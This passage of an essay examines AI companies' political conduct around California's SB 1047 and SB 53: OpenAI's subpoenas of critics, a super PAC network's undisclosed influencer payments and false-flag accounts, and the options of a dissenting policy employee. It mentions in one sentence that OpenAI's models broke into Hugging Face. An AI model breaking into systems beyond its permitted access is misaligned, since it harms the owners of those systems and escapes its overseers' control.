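In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The deputy handed him a subpoena from OpenAI demanding all his private communications about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees, as well as Tyler Johnston and the Midas Project, the watchdog group he founded. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

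Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, complained of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work, and Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas were a normal way to gather evidence and having a sheriff deliver them was standard.

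Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had a reason to ask about its funding. That reason doesn't easily explain why OpenAI demanded everything Calvin had written about SB 53, when it could have asked only whether Musk had funded Encode or helped with the bill. Johnston said that if the company had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have told it "man I wish." Encode says Musk does not fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. According to Goldman, OpenAI had not replied by October.

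None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, and SB 53 passed anyway. But a company worth about half a trillion dollars could have foreseen how such a demand would affect three people in the last weeks of a legislative session. Calvin called that time the most stressful of his professional life. Even if OpenAI only wanted to gather evidence, it should have kept its requests narrow.

OpenAI has said that its legal team, not Lehane, controls its demands for documents, so the lawyers who wrote these requests and whoever approved them are most responsible. Kwon is answerable for defending the requests. A policy employee would share the blame if they had suggested Encode as a target or asked for the SB 53 material, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The Midas Project's case has less to do with lobbying, because Johnston's dispute with OpenAI was about the company's corporate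 structure rather than a safety bill.

### Anonymous accounts and paid influencers

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz had received one of these offers herself, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, said that the resulting ads did not disclose who paid for them and that some targeted left-leaning women interested in lifestyle and family content.

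Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer," posed as one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the accounts Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Johnston had earlier caught a contractor using invented AI "journalists" to attack critics. Leading the Future said then that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.

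"John Doomer" is the worst of these cases. An undisclosed advertisement hides who paid for a message, but this account falsely attributed threats to supporters of AI safety. People who saw it could have come to believe that those supporters were dangerous.

Build American AI also says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. This is less serious, because many campaigns advertise for supporters and the people who signed up may well agree with the group. But anyone who cites the number to a legislator should also mention the advertisements.

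A more recent accusation is weaker. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X and concluded that a marketing firm had probably paid them, mostly without disclosure. Only one post named Build American AI, and it was labeled as an advertisement. Several of the campaigns attacked OpenAI for being "woke," so OpenAI is unlikely to have been behind them. Model Republic is also connected to the Midas Project, which has a dispute with OpenAI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and deserve skepticism too.

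OpenAI says it has never funded the super PAC Leading the Future or Build American AI, and the super PAC says the same. But on May 3 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal with the super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto. Leamer may have counted Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which would explain the contradiction. Even so, his texts are a reason to doubt that people inside the network distinguished between the two as clearly as OpenAI did.

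Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* alleges that Vlasto and Kwon were among the few people who amplified the anonymous accounts. Even if Kwon shared their posts, that wouldn't show he knew who ran them.

### OpenAI's own standards

In its statement of June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should state their positions on AI plainly, tell the truth about whose interests they speak for, and avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Build American AI's anonymous accounts clearly failed the last two standards, as did any influencer campaign that hid its sponsor.

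Nine days later, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the company objected that the operators had tried to enter an American debate while "hiding who they were and what motivated them." Covert interference by people linked to a foreign state raises additional problems, but the objection to hiding one's identity and motives applies equally to an American vendor with a fake account.

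OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge by these standards. Its letter on SB 53 passes because it was in the company's name and stated what the company wanted, although Lehane's later description of OpenAI's role was not very clear. The subpoenas also pass, but only because the standards don't cover intimidation. A company could be honest about who it is and what it wants while overwhelming its critics with legal demands. OpenAI also asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, which favors any company that makes some of its requests in private.

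### What open advocacy looks like

Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener was a much better way to oppose SB 1047 than the talk of prison. The firm wrote in its own name, disclosed its investments in AI companies and cited the sections of the bill it was discussing. The firm claimed that the bill would cover anyone who modified a large model, however little they spent, and Brookings answered that the firm had misread the definition of a developer. Readers could look up the definition and decide who was right.

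Anthropic's 2024 request for amendments was similarly easy to check, because the company identified the clauses it wanted to change and explained why. In 2026, OpenAI publicly asked for SB 53 to be strengthened and also specified the new duties it wanted.

Companies can't always publish their evidence. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might contain dangerous information. In that case staff can say they are withholding the details and offer to show them to officials with the right clearance. They shouldn't cite a secret result that helps their argument while keeping quiet about one that hurts it.

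### Methods that staff knew of but did not choose

An OpenAI analyst who first learned of the subpoenas from Calvin's posts isn't responsible for them. Merely learning about a bad method doesn't make someone complicit in it. Transformer reports that OpenAI employees pressed Lehane in May 2026 about the company's links to Leading the Future. They knew about some of the group's tactics, but they hadn't chosen them and probably couldn't have stopped them.

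Employees who had no part in a deceptive method can still do wrong by using what it produced. Suppose a lobbyist knows that Build American AI recruited its supporters through advertisements, but tells a senator that half a million Americans have spontaneously joined a movement against state AI laws. The lobbyist is personally deceiving the senator, even though someone else bought the advertisements. An employee who knows of the company's connection to a group and drafts a statement denying it is also personally engaged in deception.

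People with the power to stop a method bear more responsibility for it. Lehane says he was consulted when Leading the Future was starting up and has no current involvement. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he picked Vlasto to help run it, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. According to Obsolete, the two had already worked together on a cryptocurrency super PAC known for harsh attacks on politicians. If Lehane did choose Vlasto, he could have expected aggressive advertising, though not necessarily fake accounts.

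Lehane has since told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics." Obsolete asks whether he or Brockman ever told the group to stop. Brockman isn't on the policy staff, but as a major donor he had obvious influence. Lehane's influence is less certain, but he could easily have phoned the group, and the ban on super PACs coordinating with candidates wouldn't have prevented that. Outsiders don't know whether he objected in private, and he can't be blamed for failing to if he did.

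Staff may keep their distance from an outside group to respect its independence, or to benefit from its methods without hearing about them. An executive who helps create a group, has reason to suspect that it is deceiving people and avoids asking is responsible for not knowing, while a junior colleague who had no reason to suspect anything is not.

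## What can a policy employee who disagrees do?

Ruth, the analyst who helps write a letter against a safety bill she believes is good, could instead argue against the letter, refuse to work on it, say publicly that she disagrees, or quit. Since 2024 a number of AI company employees have openly opposed their employers' politics, but most were engineers and researchers. The policy staff who have spoken up mostly did so as they were leaving.

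### Objecting, refusing and correcting

Ruth can start by telling her manager why the company should support the bill, preferably before the company takes a position. If the manager disagrees and Ruth writes the letter anyway, having objected does little to excuse her. It shows that she didn't want the bill to fail, but the letter is just as likely to defeat it. Her objection matters more for the manager, who can no longer claim not to have heard the case for the bill.

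If she refuses to work on the letter, she has no part in it, even if Tom writes the same letter instead. She would still contribute a little if she took over Tom's other work so he had time to write it. A refusal is most likely to change the outcome when it comes from someone hard to replace, such as a lobbyist the governor trusts. Companies have no reason to publicize these refusals, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

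Ruth might instead work on the letter but insist that everything in it be true. This protects officials from deception, but it may also make the letter more effective in defeating a good rule. When Y Combinator told California legislators that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, it gave Scott Wiener an easy claim to refute. A careful analyst would have cut the claim and left him with only the harder arguments to answer. Ruth does more good if she can persuade the company to include facts that hurt its case, such as that the test works.

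### Disagreeing in public

On September 9, 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, AI company employees published a statement supporting it. Axios reported around 120 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 and quoted a breakdown from the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees, anonymous signatories, and employees of Anthropic, which had told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

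The best-known signatories were technical staff, such as Anthropic's cofounder Chris Olah and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, had a job closer to policy work, but he wasn't defying his boss, Elon Musk, who also supported the bill.

Lapowsky reports that Jason Kwon, who signed OpenAI's letter against the bill, sent staff a note encouraging them to sign in support of it if they wanted to. A former employee told her that some longtime staff thought the bill was fairly light-touch and were surprised that OpenAI opposed it. Kwon's note weakens the excuse of anyone there who supported the bill and kept quiet. Still, they had some reason to be careful, because until that spring, departing employees who refused to promise never to criticize OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned.

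The statement didn't prevent the veto, but it gave Newsom useful evidence. Two members of Congress had told California's legislators that the necessary tests were badly underdeveloped. In the statement, people from the companies that would have to run such tests called them feasible.

Signing a statement like this would be harder for Ruth than for an engineer. If she signs a statement praising the bill the day after telling a senator's aide that it is harmful, the aide won't know what she believes. She could sign and ask the company to take her off the bill, but that wouldn't undo the work she had already done against it.

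In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticized the company for subpoenaing its critics. Writing on X in a personal capacity, he called his post "possibly a risk to my whole career." He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and said there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, according to Goldman. Achiam wasn't on the policy staff and had no reported part in the subpoenas. Newsom had already signed SB 53, so the post came too late to help Encode during the session, but it may have made OpenAI's lawyers more reluctant to subpoena critics again.

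### Going to the authorities

A policy employee may have something to report if she learns that her company is hiding a dangerous test result or has lied to officials. Thinking the company is wrong about a bill does not give her anything to report, because companies are allowed to take mistaken positions.

The law gives a policy employee who disagrees limited protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill protected frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or breaches of its rules. But the final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most lobbyists. California's general whistleblower law covers them if they report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous model may be legal.

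SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have covered a wider group. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). But anyone who worked to defeat the bill was also working to defeat those protections, including for their own colleagues.

Ruth also has a duty of confidentiality, so the company can reasonably expect her not to pass its drafts and strategy to the other side. But she can support a public bill without revealing secrets, and the duty no longer binds her when keeping quiet would hide a serious danger. If she discovers that the company gave the governor's staff a false test result, she should ask the company to correct it. If it refuses, she can tell the governor's staff which figure is wrong without disclosing everything else she knows, ideally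 after talking to her own lawyer. In-house lawyers have stricter duties, though the American Bar Association's model rules let them reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

A promise never to criticize the company is much harder to defend, because it prohibits even criticism based on public information. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI dropped such terms from new contracts after they became public in May 2024 and released most former employees from them. Anthropic also removed them from its standard agreements.

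### Giving money to the other side

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that supports candidates who favor stricter rules for frontier AI companies. Tech workers and unions launched it in June 2026, partly to oppose Leading the Future, the network that Greg Brockman helped fund. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a $5 million group, though it had reported receipts of only about $742,000 by the end of June.

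By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a political effort against the company's president, according to Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this, and three safety researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told WIRED he was worried that his four years of work on AI's harms would go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

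Employees also gave directly to candidates. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave over $2 million to the Anthropic-backed Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Only some of this money was dissent, because the Anthropic donors were on the same side as their employer.

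These reports don't identify any of the OpenAI donors as policy staff. OpenAI lets all its employees donate in a personal capacity, so a lobbyist could donate too, although larger donations appear in public filings and colleagues would probably notice. Donating openly is very different from secretly sabotaging the company's campaign, for example by writing a deliberately weak memo. If Ruth wrote one, she would be deceiving colleagues who rely on her, when she could have refused.

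A donation doesn't cancel harmful work either. If Ruth spends the year weakening a safety rule and gives $5,000 to a candidate who supports it, she has probably still done more harm than good. Cerón Uribe is in a better position because his job was to reduce AI's risks, not to oppose the rules.

### Resigning

If Ruth resigns, she stops contributing to the company's lobbying, but she is still responsible for the letters she wrote. What she says afterwards can matter more than the resignation.

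Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left the month after the SB 1047 veto. He found the limits on publishing too tight, wanted more time for his own research, and wanted to be less biased. He had also already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He wanted governments to act faster, and expected people to take that message more seriously from an independent researcher, because they often dismiss it as hype when it comes from the industry. He didn't say he left because of OpenAI's lobbying, and he still recommended working there in many cases.

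Tom Cunningham's reasons were closer to an objection to lobbying, though he was an economist rather than a lobbyist. In his farewell message he wrote that he feared the company was stifling his team's research and turning the team into an advocacy arm.

Others left earlier. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure in May 2024 and suggested that OpenAI was sowing division among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy there, had resigned by August 2024. Within two days of OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047, they sent Newsom and the legislature's leaders a letter supporting it (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024)). This let legislators compare the company's account with that of recent former employees.

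Resignations also change who is left. A former employee told Lapowsky that Chris Lehane's growing influence was one reason some safety-focused staff left OpenAI. If everyone like Ruth leaves, the people who remain may write harsher letters.

### When is it right to stay?

Lepora and Goodin argue that someone can be complicit in a wrong and still be doing the right thing on balance. Aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps helped the killers who ran the camps, but withdrawing would have meant abandoning refugees who needed food and medical care. Helping the killers still counted against staying, but the good the agencies did could outweigh it.

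Ruth might similarly defend herself by saying that she stays to soften the company's position. Even Brundage, when he left, wrote that OpenAI needed some people inside pushing for good policies. But the agencies could see the people they were feeding, whereas Ruth is counting on persuading executives who may never listen.

Suppose the company plans to ask for a veto. If Ruth stays and helps, the bill has a 40% chance of becoming law. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, it has a 42% chance. If she stays and persuades the company to ask for amendments instead, the chance rises to 60%, but the amended bill would prevent only three-quarters as much harm as the full bill, so this is equivalent to a 45% chance of the full bill. With these numbers, staying is better than leaving only if she has more than a 40% chance of persuading the company, which is a high chance for an analyst. If the amended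 bill would prevent nine-tenths as much harm as the full bill, she would need only a one-in-seven chance.

If the company would immediately replace Ruth with someone just as good, her leaving wouldn't help the bill, so even a small chance of persuading the company would favor staying. But she can use this argument only if she is trying to persuade the company. Otherwise she is like Gardner's arms dealer, who wasn't trying to prevent anyone else's sales.

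Ruth could also stay and refuse to work on the letter, which is often better than the other two options. She would keep her chance of persuading the company without helping to defeat the bill. The argument for staying justifies writing the letter only if refusing would take away the influence she is staying for.

### What would show that staying works?

Ruth would have good evidence of her influence if the company had planned to seek a veto, she objected in writing, and the executive who changed the plan said her objection was the reason. Polite attention from executives who change nothing is not evidence of influence, and neither is a moderate position that the company might have taken anyway. She should also decide in advance what would make her leave. Otherwise she can always tell herself that she will make a difference on the next bill, and her salary and shares will make this easy to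 believe.

The best public evidence that staff can change a company's politics concerns Brockman's donations. After employees pressed Lehane about Leading the Future in May 2026, OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 1, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction."

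The title *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives employees the credit. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), citing the New York Times, attributes the decision more generally to an intense backlash. Employees probably contributed to the backlash, but so did outsiders. The decision also didn't undo the $25 million that the Brockmans had already given.

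There is less evidence that employees have changed a company's position on a bill. OpenAI kept opposing SB 1047 after 15 of its employees publicly supported the bill. In 2026 it asked for a stronger SB 53, but this was a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that incident explains the change at least as well as employee persuasion would. An analyst who stays to influence the company will therefore probably need allies or a senior sponsor.

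### Who can afford to object?

Someone in Lehane's position can change what the company asks for, so he has more reason to object than an assistant does, and less excuse for going along. A senior lobbyist with savings and valuable shares can also afford to quit, while an assistant supporting a family on one salary may not be able to.

Visas can make quitting harder still. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If Ruth is on this visa and has children at a local school, it would be harsh to blame her much for not resigning in the middle of a campaign.

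These pressures are good reasons not to resign or speak to journalists. They are weaker reasons not to ask for a different assignment, and they hardly excuse putting a false claim in a letter to a governor. They also become weaker excuses over time, because Ruth can look for another job while she keeps this one. If she is still writing letters against good bills two years later and hasn't looked, her visa is a much weaker excuse.

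### What technical colleagues owe

When a company writes to a governor that a safety test is unworkable, officials tend to believe the claim because the company employs some of the world's best AI engineers. The company is using the engineers' reputation even if nobody asked for their opinion. An engineer who knows the claim is false should say so, at least inside the company, especially if the letter cites their test results.

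Most engineers can't follow every bill and aren't obliged to donate $200,000, but they can read the company's public letters on major safety bills and ask the policy team about anything that looks wrong. Many can also object at less risk than policy staff can, since a policy analyst may be easier to replace. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have talent that is hard to replace and presumably have job security.

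In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). About ten times as many people signed it as had signed the SB 1047 statement, but signing it took less courage, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and the request was general enough that a company could welcome it and still oppose the next bill to put it into practice.

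If that happens, the engineers who signed will be well placed to ask their policy colleagues why. Someone like Ruth may already have raised the same objection, but executives would find it harder to ignore a few hundred engineers than one analyst.
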